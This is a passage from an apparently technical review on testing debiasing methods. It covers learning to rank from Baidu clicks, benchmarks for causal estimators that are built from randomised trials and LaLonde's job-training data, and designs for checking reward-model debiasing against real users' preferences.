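The simulated clicks follow the position-based model exactly, so a correction based on that model has the right form. The experts' grades both generate the clicks and serve as the correct answers, so the simulated users share the experts' opinions. On a real search engine, clicks may not follow the model, and users may disagree with the experts.

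### Baidu's real clicks

The Baidu-ULTR dataset contains more than 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022 and a separate set of 7,008 queries for which experts graded nearly 400,000 results. When Zou and others released the data, they reported that four well-known debiasing methods did no better overall than a model trained on raw clicks.

*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) found serious flaws in those first experiments. A random order scored higher than every trained model. The test of inverse propensity scoring used position-bias values built into a software package instead of estimates from Baidu's clicks. About a fifth of the documents were placeholders, such as a box listing what other people had searched for.

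Hager and colleagues repeated the comparison on cleaned data with about 1.8 million training sessions. They trained a new language model to represent the texts, tuned every ranking method and ran each five times. They measured performance by DCG@10, which adds up credit for relevant results in the top ten, giving less to those ranked lower.

The table shows the results with the new text features. The three ranking losses are different rules for learning from clicks. They train the model to predict each click separately, to compare all the results on a page, or to focus on the pairs whose order matters most, as LambdaRank does.

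| Ranking loss | DCG@10 without correction | DCG@10 with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Each result separately | 7.55 | 7.44 to 7.66 |
| Whole page | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| LambdaRank | 8.23 | 8.22 |

The corrections changed the score by about 0.1 at most. Switching from the first loss to LambdaRank raised it by 0.69, and replacing Baidu's original text features with the new ones raised the uncorrected score under the first loss by 1.4. A few gains from correction were statistically significant, but they were tiny and inconsistent across the three sets of features. The corrections had larger effects when used to train the whole language model. One of the four helped, the other three hurt, and the best model used no correction.

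All the corrections that predict click probabilities improved those predictions, but this is weaker evidence of success than it may seem. A model that accounts for position can predict clicks better simply because people click more at the top, even if its relevance estimates are no better. Tests on held-out outcomes in effect estimation have the same weakness.

BM25, an old formula that rates a document by how well its words match the query, scored 9.54. It outscored every model trained on clicks, including models that received the BM25 score as an input. Training on clicks therefore moved these models away from the experts' ranking, with or without a correction for position.

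### Why the corrections did not help

One possible explanation is that Baidu's users had little position bias to correct. Hager and colleagues consider this unlikely, because four ways of estimating the bias gave similar results, all showing a steep fall from the first position. The agreement between these estimates also makes it less likely that the data contained too few swaps to separate position from relevance.

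Another explanation is that the position-based model is too simple. Mao, Zou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Whole Page Unbiased Learning to Rank* that a result with a video takes up more space and often gets more clicks, whatever its position. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, by Niu and others (2025), considers that users may have different interests or devices.

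In *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested a third addition to the model on Baidu's clicks. About two-thirds of the sessions with any clicks have exactly one, and only 1.2% have more than two. People often stop once they have found what they need, so a relevant result may get no click even if they saw it. The researchers' method, DualIPW, gives less weight to pages where this seems likely.

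They scored the methods by nDCG@10, which divides DCG@10 by the DCG@10 of a perfect ranking. The uncorrected model scored 0.495. Two corrections for position alone scored 0.493 and 0.495, which agrees with the 2024 result. DualIPW scored 0.502. A better model of users seems to help, but the gain of 0.007 is too small for this to be the whole explanation.

Baidu's existing ranking system may also have caused problems, because it already puts relevant results near the top. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke studied this in two-tower models, which predict clicks by adding the outputs of one network for relevance and another for bias. They prove that a strong existing ranking causes no bias if the model can represent users' behaviour exactly and the effects of position and relevance can be separated in the data. If the model is wrong, the existing ranking can make its errors worse. For example, if the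 old system promotes recent news but the new model has no information about dates, recent articles at the top get more clicks than the model predicts, and it may attribute the extra clicks to position.

Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke also found a flaw in some simulations. To imitate a strong search engine, researchers had sorted documents directly by the experts' grades. The features in these datasets can't fully predict the grades, so the simulated search engine uses information that the new model lacks, much like the dates in the news example. When they instead sorted documents with a model trained on the features, the harm from a strong existing ranking shrank greatly, which shows that simulations can make a method look worse than it is, as well as better.

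### Clicks and expert grades

The corrections may also have failed because clicks and expert grades measure different things. People click on results they expect to be useful at that moment, while experts judge a result without knowing the person's situation. The clicks also cover only the top ten results, whereas the experts graded documents drawn from the top 1,000, many of them presumably much less relevant. Only 12.7% of the graded queries appear in the training sessions that Hager and colleagues used.

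*Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) provides some evidence for both differences. Yu, Bi and colleagues trained ranking models on either clicks or relevance labels from a language model, using Baidu's data and a smaller public dataset. The click-trained models did better on frequent queries and made better use of signs of a document's authority and quality. The models trained on language-model labels did better on rarer queries and were better at matching a document's meaning to the query and at rejecting irrelevant documents.

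Adding known irrelevant documents to the training data improved the click-trained models. This fits the idea that their original training data contained too few bad results, which could partly explain why simple word matching beat them on the experts' wider selection of documents. Correcting for position can't fix this problem, because it only reweights clicks on documents that were already near the top.

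If users and experts want different things, a correction could help users and still score low against the experts' grades. But the low score does show that the simulations left out something important, because the simulated users were built to share the experts' opinions. Hager and colleagues recommend evaluating methods, where possible, on the tasks they are trained for, such as estimating the bias or increasing clicks.

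### Newer results on the Baidu data

Two later papers report better scores than the 2024 comparison. *RewardRank* (2025), written by the method's developers, reports a DCG@10 of 8.42 on Baidu's clicks, compared with 8.23 for uncorrected LambdaRank in the 2024 experiments. The improvement is modest, and the score is still well below BM25's 9.54.

Islam and colleagues report much larger gains. Their method predicts each result's position in the old ranking from its features. The difference between the actual and predicted position reflects other influences on that ranking. The method then adds this difference, multiplied by the features, to the model that learns from clicks. They tested it on simulated clicks from three datasets and on real clicks from Baidu. The table gives nDCG@10 for some of the neural ranking models.

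| Method | Yahoo, simulated clicks | MSLR, simulated clicks | Istella, simulated clicks | Baidu, real clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.782 | 0.448 | 0.705 | 0.415 |
| RegressionEM | 0.775 | 0.426 | 0.699 | 0.532 |
| Dual learning algorithm | 0.788 | 0.457 | 0.710 | 0.434 |
| MULTR | 0.789 | 0.462 | 0.715 | 0.437 |
| Islam's method | 0.794 | 0.467 | 0.721 | 0.553 |

The older methods ranked differently in simulation than on Baidu's real clicks. RegressionEM, which estimates relevance and position bias together, had a lower nDCG than the uncorrected model in all three simulations but was the best older method on Baidu. MULTR was the best older neural method in all three simulations but gained only 0.022 over the uncorrected model on Baidu. Choosing among the older methods by simulated nDCG would have missed most of the available improvement. On a second metric, RegressionEM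 beat the uncorrected model in the simulations, so part of the reversal depends on the choice of metric.

The large gains on Baidu's data conflict with the 2024 comparison, where RegressionEM made little difference. One reason may be that the researchers tuned their methods differently. Hager and colleagues used the experts' grades only for the final evaluation, whereas Islam and colleagues also used them to tune every method in their main Baidu comparison. Tuning on the grades could favour methods with more settings to adjust, and it gives each method some information about the experts' preferences that clicks alone would not provide. Islam and colleagues also developed a way to tune the methods on corrected clicks, but they report its results only for the three simulated datasets. Running it on Baidu's data would show how much of the improvement remains when a search engine has only clicks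 to learn from.

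## Randomised trials as a test of causal methods

A convincing test of a causal method needs both real confounding and a trustworthy estimate of the true effect. Researchers have used randomised trials to combine the two in several ways, listed here from the most to the least simulated.

| Design | What the researchers still decide | Could an unrecorded confounder bias the result? | Main weakness |
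|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampled trial | Who stays in the sample | Only if they hide one on purpose | Noise, because they discard records |
| People randomised to choose a treatment or be assigned one | The treatments on offer | Yes | Very few cases |
| Trial with an outside comparison group | Which comparison group to use | Yes | Differing populations |
| Advertising experiment | Which users to compare | Yes | One unusual kind of selection |
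| Emulated drug trial | Which trial to copy, and how | Yes | Differing populations, and answers known in advance |

### Turning a trial into confounded data

Gentzel and colleagues give a simple algorithm for subsampling a trial:

1. Pick a covariate that predicts the outcome, such as age, and a rule that turns it into a probability of treatment.
2. For each person in the trial, draw a treatment at random with that probability.
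3. Keep the person if the drawn treatment is the one they really received. Otherwise discard them.

Suppose a trial has 500 young and 500 old people and treats half of each group. The rule draws the treatment with probability 0.8 for the young and 0.2 for the old.

| Group | People in the trial | Chance of staying | Expected number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, treated | 250 | 0.8 | 200 |
| Young, untreated | 250 | 0.2 | 50 |
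| Old, treated | 250 | 0.2 | 50 |
| Old, untreated | 250 | 0.8 | 200 |

The 500 people left are the confounded sample from the earlier two-group example, where a plain comparison gives an effect of 5.6 instead of 2. Here the full trial gives the effect of 2, so nobody has to invent an outcome formula.

A balanced trial always loses half its records this way, however strong the confounding. If the rule draws the treatment with probability p, a person stays with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. Researchers can still use the discarded half to test a method's predictions of outcomes by weighting it to match the retained sample. It contains 50 treated and 200 untreated young people, and weights of 4 and 0.25 turn these into the retained sample's 200 and 50.

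Researchers can also create a hidden confounder by deleting the age column, but they can't control how strongly age affects the outcome. If that effect is weak, even a strict selection rule produces little bias.

Gentzel and colleagues used seven methods to estimate the average effect in each of 37 datasets. The methods, all run with default settings, were propensity score matching, inverse propensity weighting, outcome regression, BART, causal forests, a doubly robust estimator and a neural network. Fifteen of the datasets came from trials, on subjects from plant health to voter turnout. Three came from computer systems that can record both potential outcomes, and nine came from simulators. The other ten, from the ACIC contest and a similar IBM collection, had simulated outcomes.

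On the trial data, the methods' errors centred on zero and were very similar, although those from matching varied the most. The methods also performed alike on the computer systems and the simulators, but differed much more on the ten datasets with simulated outcomes. Gentzel and colleagues suggest that the formulas used to simulate outcomes may be more complicated than real outcomes, in which case such benchmarks exaggerate how much the choice of method matters.

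The way the confounding arose could also explain the difference. In the 27 datasets where the methods agreed, the researchers had biased the treatment using a single covariate. The other ten came with their own complicated treatment formulas. Gentzel and colleagues repeated the experiment with two covariates and got much the same results, which is some evidence against this explanation. But adjusting for one or two recorded covariates is easy, which may be the only reason all seven methods scored nearly the same.

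### Keeping the same mix of people

Keith, Feldman and colleagues (2023) show in *RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation* that the algorithm is flawed when a trial treats more or fewer than half its participants. Suppose a trial of 2,000 people, half young and half old, treated 30% of each group.

| Group | People in the trial | Left by the original algorithm | Left by rejection sampling |
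|---|---|---|---|
| Young, treated | 300 | 240 | 300 |
| Young, untreated | 700 | 140 | 75 |
| Old, treated | 300 | 60 | 75 |
| Old, untreated | 700 | 560 | 300 |

The original algorithm leaves a sample that is only 38% young, while the trial is half young. This doesn't matter if the effect is the same at every age. But if the treatment adds 4 for the young and nothing for the old, the trial's average effect is 2, while correctly comparing within age groups and averaging over the sample gives 0.38 × 4 = 1.52. The test would wrongly count the difference of 0.48 as error in the method.

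Rejection sampling, the correction that Keith and colleagues propose, keeps each person with probability

P*(treatment received | covariates) / [M × P(treatment received)]

P* is the treatment probability that the researchers want in the confounded sample, and P is the probability in the trial. M is the largest value of P*/P, here 0.8/0.3, and it prevents any probability from exceeding 1. All the treated young people stay, for example, but only about 11% of the untreated young do. The sample remains half young, and 80% of the young and 20% of the old are treated, as intended. However, the sample is smaller, with 750 people instead of 1,000.

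Keith and colleagues checked this on simulated trials, using an estimator with the correct covariates and formula, so any bias had to come from the sampling. With 30% treated and a true effect of 2.5, the average error was 0.222 under the original algorithm and 0.009 under rejection sampling. With 50% treated, the errors were 0.009 and 0.007, so the flaw hardly matters in balanced trials.

They also used a real trial with about 70,000 observations, in which an academic search engine varied the order of two buttons. Putting the "enhanced reader" button first raised the share of users who clicked it by 11 percentage points. The researchers took the 4,379 observations on physics and medicine papers and made the field of study the confounder. The methods received only the papers' titles and abstracts, from which the field is easy to infer.

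Ignoring the confounding gave an average error of 21% of the true effect. Adjusting for the field itself still gave an error of 12%, because the sample was small and only 7% of users clicked. With so much noise, the test can't distinguish good methods from slightly better ones, but it can identify bad ones, such as an outcome model based on linear methods, which had an error of 146%.

### Scoring individual effects without knowing them

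A trial shows only one outcome per person, so it seems unable to test estimates of the CATE. Yu and Sun (2024), in *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?*, found a way to rank such estimates anyway. If τ is the true effect and τ̂ the estimate, the squared error is

(τ̂ − τ)² = τ² + τ̂² − 2τ̂τ

The first term is the same for every method, so it can't affect the ranking. Dropping it and averaging the rest over people gives

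Q = E[τ̂² − 2τ̂τ]

Q still contains the unknown τ, but in a trial a weighted outcome can replace it. For a treated person, this is the outcome divided by the probability of treatment. For an untreated person, it is minus the outcome divided by the probability of no treatment. In the balanced trial above, the weighted outcome is 12/0.5 = 24 for a treated young person and −10/0.5 = −20 for an untreated one. Both values are far from the true effect of 2, but their average equals it.

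The table shows three estimates for that trial, where the true effect is 2 for everybody.

| Estimated effect for everyone | Mean squared error | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −4 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5.6 | 12.96 | 8.96 |

Q is always 4 less than the squared error, so the two give the same ranking. Predicting no effect for anyone always gives a Q of zero, so a method with a positive Q is worse than predicting no effect. Because the weighted outcomes are so noisy, Yu and Sun mostly used a version that also subtracts predicted outcomes, much as the DR-learner does. On simulated data, this version's rankings came closer to the true ones as the test set grew.

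The study drew 43,200 confounded samples from 12 large trials, ran 16 methods on each sample, and scored the estimates on a separate randomised part of each trial. Overall, 62% of the estimates did worse than predicting no effect. In the samples where a constant-effect estimate did better than predicting no effect, 80% of the CATE estimates failed to beat that constant. The table covers the 96% of samples in which at least one method did better than predicting no effect.

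| Method | Samples where it did best | Samples where it did worse than predicting no effect |
|---|---|---|
| S-learner, XGBoost | 25.5% | 6.3% |
| S-learner, regression | 12.9% | 31.2% |
| DragonNet | 12.1% | 43.8% |
| R-learner, regression | 6.2% | 61.2% |
| DR-learner, regression | 6.1% | 59.2% |
| Causal forest | 0.5% | 76.0% |
| T-learner, XGBoost | 0.5% | 76.7% |

The S-learner tends to give the treatment little or no weight. This is usually a weakness, but it probably helps here by keeping the estimated effects close to zero, which adds little error if the true effects are small. The R- and DR-learners, causal forests and related methods have better theoretical guarantees and made up nine of the 16 methods, but together they won only 30% of the time.

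These failures are weak evidence about how the methods handle confounding. Yu and Sun used a neural network to choose which records to keep. The network used only recorded covariates, and the methods received the same ones, so ignorability held by construction, as in IHDP. They varied the sample size, the share treated and the complexity of the selection rule, but not the strength of the confounding. Running the methods on randomised samples of the same size would show how many of the failures come from confounding. Many may come from noise, because 1,000 to 8,000 people is a small sample for estimating how an effect varies.

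Eight of the 12 trials are experiments within one American survey, testing how the wording of a question changes the share of people who answer "too much". The others concern online advertising, marketing e-mails, credit-card payment plans and aspirin for stroke. A single survey therefore has two-thirds of the weight in the 62% figure. The figure is still a reason for caution about applying these methods with standard settings, especially since on IHDP the same kinds of method seem to differ mainly in how well they perform, rather than in whether they are useful at all.

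### LaLonde's test and the long dispute over it

Subsampling tests whether a method can undo a selection rule that researchers wrote, whereas LaLonde's 1986 study of job training used real selection. The programme served people with very poor employment prospects. In the trial samples LaLonde used, it raised later earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. He then replaced the trial's control group with people from two national surveys and tried to recover these figures.

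The survey groups were very different from the trainees. Men in the trial earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with $14,000 in one survey and $19,000 in the other. According to Imbens and Xu, the resulting estimates were often large and negative and varied widely between methods. Tests of how well each model fitted the data did little to identify the good ones.

In 1999 Dehejia and Wahba reached the opposite conclusion. They kept only the men whose 1974 earnings were on record, which left 185 of the 297 trainees and raised the trial's estimate to $1,794. They then used propensity scores to find comparable men in the surveys, and their estimates came close to the trial's. Smith and Todd replied with a matching method that compares changes in earnings. The dispute was partly about which trainees to include, and *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models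 using Riesz Representation* (2025) lists the three samples Smith and Todd used: LaLonde's, Dehejia and Wahba's, and a subset of the latter who had joined the experiment early.

Imbens and Xu reran the comparison with ten estimators, from simple regression to doubly robust machine learning. They also removed people who had no close counterpart in the other group.

| Trainees and comparison group | Trial's estimate | Estimates using the survey |
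|---|---|---|
| Dehejia and Wahba's men, Current Population Survey | $1,794 | All positive, several close to the trial's |
| The same, trimmed | $1,911 | All near the trial's |
| Dehejia and Wahba's men, Panel Study of Income Dynamics | $1,794 | From $4 to $2,420 |
| The same, trimmed | $306 | All negative |
| LaLonde's original men, either survey | $886 before trimming | Mostly negative, even with good overlap |

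(The first and third rows leave out the plain difference in averages, which was −$8,497 and −$15,204.)

After trimming, the estimators gave similar results, but these were not always correct. Only the first survey combined with Dehejia and Wahba's sample of men gave consistently good results, and Imbens and Xu describe this combination as an outlier. Most papers on new methods use it, so many of their successes come from an unusually favourable case.

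Estimates of how the effect varied with trainees' characteristics were worse. For the first row of the table, estimates from the trial ranged from a loss of $236 to a gain of $3,817. Those from the survey comparison ranged from a loss of $5,667 to a gain of $7,102, even though the average was about right.

The test is also noisy. In the fourth row, the trial's estimate of $306 is not significantly different from zero, and the negative estimates are not significantly different from $306. Data on a few hundred trainees in one programme can reveal an error of $8,000 but can't show which of two reasonable methods is better.

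### Effects known to be zero

A negative control, or placebo test, is a case where researchers know that the true effect is zero, so any effect a method finds is an error. LaLonde's data allow such a test on 1975 earnings, because the training began later and could not have changed them.

Imbens and Xu removed 1975 earnings and employment from the covariates and estimated the "effect" of training on 1975 earnings. With the trial's own control group, the estimate was close to zero. With either survey, every estimator produced a large and statistically significant negative estimate, before and after trimming. This was true even of the combination that had matched the trial so well, so a researcher without the trial's results would have had good reason to distrust an estimate that happened to be right.

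The failed test does not prove that the main estimate is confounded. To run it, Imbens and Xu had to leave out 1975 earnings, a covariate that the main analysis includes, and this omission may explain the failure. The test may instead have failed because of an unrecorded trait, such as perseverance, that affects both who enters training and what they earn.

Imbens and Xu reanalysed a survey of Massachusetts lottery players, which compares people who won prizes of different sizes and records their earnings for six years before the win. They found no sign of hidden confounding in placebo tests. Having several years of earlier earnings helps because some can serve as covariates and others as the placebo outcome. Researchers can also test a fake treatment, for instance by comparing two untreated groups. If the groups' outcomes still differ after adjustment, the groups probably differ in some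 unrecorded way.

Researchers can run negative controls without a trial, on the same records they want to analyse. But an estimator that always returned zero would pass them all. Negative controls can also miss a hidden confounder that affects the real outcome but not the placebo outcome. If doctors prefer to treat non-smokers, for example, a placebo outcome unrelated to smoking will show no bias even though the main estimate is wrong. Passing is therefore weaker evidence than matching a good trial, but it is available to far more analysts.

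### Randomising people to choose

Shadish, Clark and Steiner avoided the problem of differing populations and definitions in *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers?* (2008). They randomly split 445 students between two experiments. In one, the researchers randomly assigned each student to mathematics or vocabulary training, while in the other the students chose for themselves. Everything else was the same, so any difference between the two results had to come from the students' choices or from chance.

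Linear regression removed 84–94% of the bias that arose from letting students choose their training. Propensity score methods removed about 58–96%, depending on the outcome and the method. They did poorly when the researchers built the scores only from sex, age, marital status and ethnicity instead of a broader set of measurements that might predict a student's choice. In this experiment, the covariates seem to have mattered at least as much as the method.

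This design is probably the cleanest of those with real selection, but it is hard to repeat where the stakes are high. Participants have to be willing to accept either treatment, and the researchers have to be free to let some of them choose. A short vocabulary lesson meets these conditions, but surgery or a prison sentence does not. The researchers could also guess in advance why a student might avoid mathematics and measure those reasons, whereas analysts of existing records can use only what was already recorded.

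### Advertising experiments

Online advertising offers far more cases and far less noise. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 Facebook experiments with a median size of about 7.3 million users. Each experiment randomised which users were eligible to see a campaign. Facebook's auctions then determined which eligible users saw it, and in the median experiment 77% of them saw at least one advert.

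The researchers set the control group aside and compared eligible users who saw the adverts with eligible users who did not, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to. They had more than 5,000 features per user, including past purchases, interests and Facebook's predictions of who would respond. One method grouped users with similar propensity scores, and the other was double machine learning, which works like the R-learner. Both methods used predictions from deep neural networks.

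The table gives the median lift, which is the percentage by which the adverts raised each outcome.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For final steps, the better method's median estimate was nearly five times too high. With millions of users per experiment, noise cannot explain errors this large and consistent. The two groups also come from the same platform at the same time, so the explanations for LaLonde's case do not apply. The remaining explanation is confounding that the 5,000 features did not capture.

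Gordon and colleagues think this is more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Each time an advert might appear, an auction weighs the bids, the user's predicted response and the advert's relevance at that moment. Facebook does not keep all this information for later analysis, and storing it for billions of auctions would be very expensive. Both methods did better when fewer eligible users had seen the adverts, which left more unexposed users for comparison, and when campaigns aimed at new customers instead of people who already knew the advertiser.

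These results count against the hope that enough covariates will make ignorability true. But they come from one platform, whose system is designed to find people likely to respond. A doctor's or a teacher's decisions may be easier to reconstruct from records. The experiments show that a method can be badly wrong even with flexible models, a huge sample and data that are excellent by ordinary standards.

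### Emulating drug trials

Medical researchers have found better agreement. In a target trial emulation, they write a trial protocol, including who may enter, which treatments to compare and when follow-up begins, and then apply it to routine patient records. The largest project, RCT-DUPLICATE, emulated 32 drug trials with American insurance claims. The claims came from two commercial databases and Medicare, and the project combined their estimates when more than one source could support an emulation (*Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*).

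*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 between the trials' results and the emulations. In the paper's own review of 106 pairs from 49 studies, the correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 in the 62 pairs where the emulation had closely followed the trial's design. A July correction to the paper removed one pair and fixed several data errors, which changed the results slightly.

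Correlation can mislead here, because emulations that halved every effect would still correlate perfectly with the trials. The review therefore also divides each emulation's relative effect by the trial's. The average ratio was 0.97, close to the ideal of 1, but it was 0.76 for blood clots in the veins and 1.20 for respiratory outcomes. Averages can also hide large errors in opposite directions. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which drew on 29 earlier reviews, found a median ratio of 0.92. Yet 43.2% of its comparisons showed "extreme" differences, and in 17.6% the observational and trial results differed significantly and pointed in opposite directions.

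Another common measure counts two results as agreeing unless they differ significantly. *Cardiovascular outcomes of semaglutide and tirzepatide for patients with type 2 diabetes* gives the formula:

Z = (trial estimate − emulation estimate) / √(SE²_trial + SE²_emulation)

where SE is the standard error and an absolute value of Z below 1.96 counts as agreement. By this measure, 79% of the pairs in Wang, Tang and colleagues' review agreed. But the measure is generous to imprecise studies. Suppose a trial finds no effect and an emulation finds that the drug cuts the risk by 30%, and both have a standard error of 0.15 on the logarithmic scale. Z is then about 1.7 in size, so the two "agree", although a doctor would draw very different conclusions from them.

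When the results differ, confounding is only one possible reason. Some trials make patients stop their existing medicines at the start, which is unusual in ordinary care. Others begin treatment in hospital, where insurance claims do not record individual drugs, or test drugs that take a long time to work. An analysis of 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs found that these three features explained much of the disagreement. That is plausible, but the analysis considered eight candidate features with only 29 pairs, so some features would probably appear to matter by chance.

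The 32 trials are not typical either. The project chose trials that it had a reasonable chance of reproducing with its databases, with measurable outcomes and entry criteria. This is a sensible way to test the approach, because emulating a trial reveals little if its main outcome is missing from the records. But the correlation of 0.82 applies to questions that suit insurance claims data, and it would probably be lower for other questions.

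Analysts who know a trial's result can also steer towards it without meaning to. An emulation involves dozens of reasonable choices about patients, covariates and follow-up, and an analyst may keep looking for mistakes until the answer matches and then stop. Journals may also be less interested in emulations that fail to match the trial. Only 17 of the 49 studies in the review had publicly registered a protocol. LaLonde's data have the same problem, because developers of new methods have known for decades that the answer is $1,794.

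The best protection is to finish the analysis before the trial's results are published. RCT-DUPLICATE included some trials that were still running when it selected them, according to *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations*. The study of semaglutide and tirzepatide compared its estimate with the results of a large trial, SURPASS-CVOT, once they became available. A collection of such predictions would come close to the contest Karavani and colleagues proposed, though it would grow only as fast as new trials finish.

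## Testing reward-model debiasing with real users

Researchers could often replace simulated confounding in preference data with a real experiment. Unlike doctors, who can rarely assign treatments at random, they can easily show people randomly chosen prompts and chatbot replies and ask which reply they prefer. The table lists five ways to run such an experiment. Researchers have carried out parts of several, but there seems to be no complete test of a debiasing method with real users.

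| Design | What it estimates | Assumption it removes | Has anyone done it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give people randomly chosen prompts to judge | What each group prefers on prompts typical of another group | The prompts people see are unrelated to their preferences | Yes, in a survey that did not test debiasing |
| Randomise people to write prompts or receive them | How much choosing one's own prompts distorts the recorded preferences | Researchers know which user traits cause the confounding | Apparently not |
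| Randomise part of a chatbot's live traffic | How a reply or model affects users' reactions | The system's usual choice of reply is unrelated to how users would react | In part |
| Rewrite one feature of a reply | How that feature affects a reward or a person's choice | Replies with and without the feature are otherwise alike | Yes, for rewards |
| Train a chatbot on the debiased reward and let people judge it | How debiasing affects the finished chatbot | Accuracy on a fixed set of replies predicts the chatbot's quality | In part |

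### Judging other people's prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe randomly allocating prompts and replies across a representative population as the gold standard. Their own experiment used GPT-3.5 for the labels on mismatched prompts, but people could supply those labels instead. Researchers would recruit users with different goals, draw prompts at random from a common pool and record which replies the users prefer. They could then train reward models on ordinary logs and test them on cases such as experts' judgments of answers to beginners' questions.

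*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) has already used this kind of random assignment in a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts drawn at random from a set of 60 everyday requests and chose among four replies. The researchers had selected three of the replies to express different values, such as traditional and secular ones. The survey was meant to measure how much people's preferences vary, so it did not test a debiasing method. A similar survey could test one if it recorded people's goals and used prompts written by each group.

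Random prompts do not guarantee overlap among the replies. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but researchers can't learn this from their choices if the chatbot offers only secular replies. Averaged across 21 language models, 15% of sets of four replies included one with traditional values. The share rose to 60% when the researchers asked a model to write four replies that represent diverse values.

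They then trained language models to favour particular values. With ordinary sets of replies, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time, close to chance. With the more varied sets, they won about 70–90% of comparisons. A GPT-4o judge both labelled the training data and scored the results, so the experiment shows that varied replies make a preference easier to learn but doesn't show whether people liked the trained models better.

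The main weakness of random prompts is that people must judge answers to questions they would never ask. Someone who can't program may have to guess which of two programs works. Assigning prompts at random also doesn't randomize people's goals, so a difference between experts and beginners could come from age or education. This is a problem for estimating the effect of expertise itself, though it matters little for predicting what each group prefers.

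Another experiment would randomise people either to write their own prompts or to receive someone else's, much as Shadish, Clark and Steiner randomised whether students could choose their training. Suppose there are equal numbers of experts, who always prefer short answers, and beginners, who always prefer long ones, and that experts write 80% of the hard prompts. The short answer to a hard prompt would then win 80% of the time when people judge answers to their own prompts, but 50% of the time when prompts are assigned at random. The 30-point gap is the bias from letting people choose their prompts, and researchers can measure it without knowing that expertise caused it. They could then train a debiased reward model on the choices of people who wrote their own prompts and check whether it predicts the choices of people who were assigned theirs.

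The gap could also arise because people know what they meant by their own question and may read the answers more carefully. Researchers can check this if they record expertise, by comparing experts who judge answers to their own hard questions with experts who judge answers to another expert's. The experiment would cost little more than ordinary data collection, since both groups produce usable preference labels.

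### What public datasets record

Existing datasets allow only approximations to these experiments. HH-RLHF does not link its choices to individual workers or record their demographic traits. According to *MixDPO* (2026), PRISM has demographic information and value profiles for more than 1,500 annotators, and its conversations include unguided ones as well as ones about values or controversial topics. Researchers can use the recorded traits to adjust for some differences between users, but they cannot adjust for traits that PRISM leaves out.

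Zhang and colleagues also released Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. Its annotators judged replies both to prepared prompts and to prompts they wrote themselves, so researchers can compare the same person's choices in the two settings. But the annotators apparently did the two tasks in a fixed order, so practice or tiredness could explain part of any difference.

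At least ten people judged replies to each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, so researchers testing reward models can estimate how much people disagree about the same replies. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting such explanations as clues to users' goals. But the explanations may be incomplete, because people who like a reply for its confident tone might sincerely praise its accuracy.

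### How many comparisons a test needs

Debiasing often has small effects, so a test with people can easily be too small to detect them. In the HH-RLHF simulation with ρ = 0.9, the Base model predicted 55.9% of preferences on mismatched prompts and the Adversarial model 58.9%. Suppose the true accuracies are 56% and 59%, and researchers score each model on a separate sample. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference that is significant at the 5% level, they need this many comparisons per model:

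n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.56 × 0.44 + 0.59 × 0.41) / 0.03² ≈ 4,250

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The two models together need about 8,500 comparisons.

Scoring both models on the same comparisons is usually much cheaper, because pairs that both models get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference. If exactly one model is right on 20% of the pairs, the calculation becomes

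n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.20 / 0.03² ≈ 1,740

and the same 1,740 comparisons serve both models. If the models' errors were unrelated, exactly one would be right on about 49% of pairs, and the test would need about 4,250 shared comparisons.

These calculations treat every comparison as independent, but one person's choices tend to be similar. Suppose each person judges 20 pairs and the difference between the models' results has a correlation of 0.05 across one person's pairs. The required number of comparisons then rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, from 1,740 to about 3,400, which would require 170 people. Zhang and colleagues paid their Community Alignment annotators $28 to $90 an hour. At those rates and two minutes per comparison, the work would take about 113 hours and cost roughly $3,200 to $10,200 in pay. A university group could afford that, although recruiting enough people with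 unusual goals might be difficult.

### Randomising part of the live traffic

A company could test debiasing inside its chatbot without hiring annotators. For a small share of conversations, it would randomly choose which of two replies the user sees. It would train reward models with and without debiasing on the other conversations, then compare how well they predict users' reactions in the randomised ones. Randomising could remove a bias that ordinary logs often contain. For example, if the company sends hard questions to its strongest model, users may react badly to that model's replies because the questions were hard.

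There seems to be no published test of this kind for a debiased reward model. The closest is by Meta researchers Han, Chen and colleagues (2025). In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they used reactions to the Meta AI chatbot to train a reward model that predicts whether a reply will receive a heart (a "Love reaction"). For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, they compared the average predicted score on 10,000 fixed prompts with the change in hearts that Meta had measured in A/B tests, which show different versions to different groups of users. The correlation was 0.95.

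This is good evidence that the reward model could rank those ten versions by the hearts they would receive. It is weaker evidence that the model scores individual replies for the right reasons, because errors on particular replies can cancel in an average. Meta had also not trained any of the ten versions to earn hearts, so training had not pushed them to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

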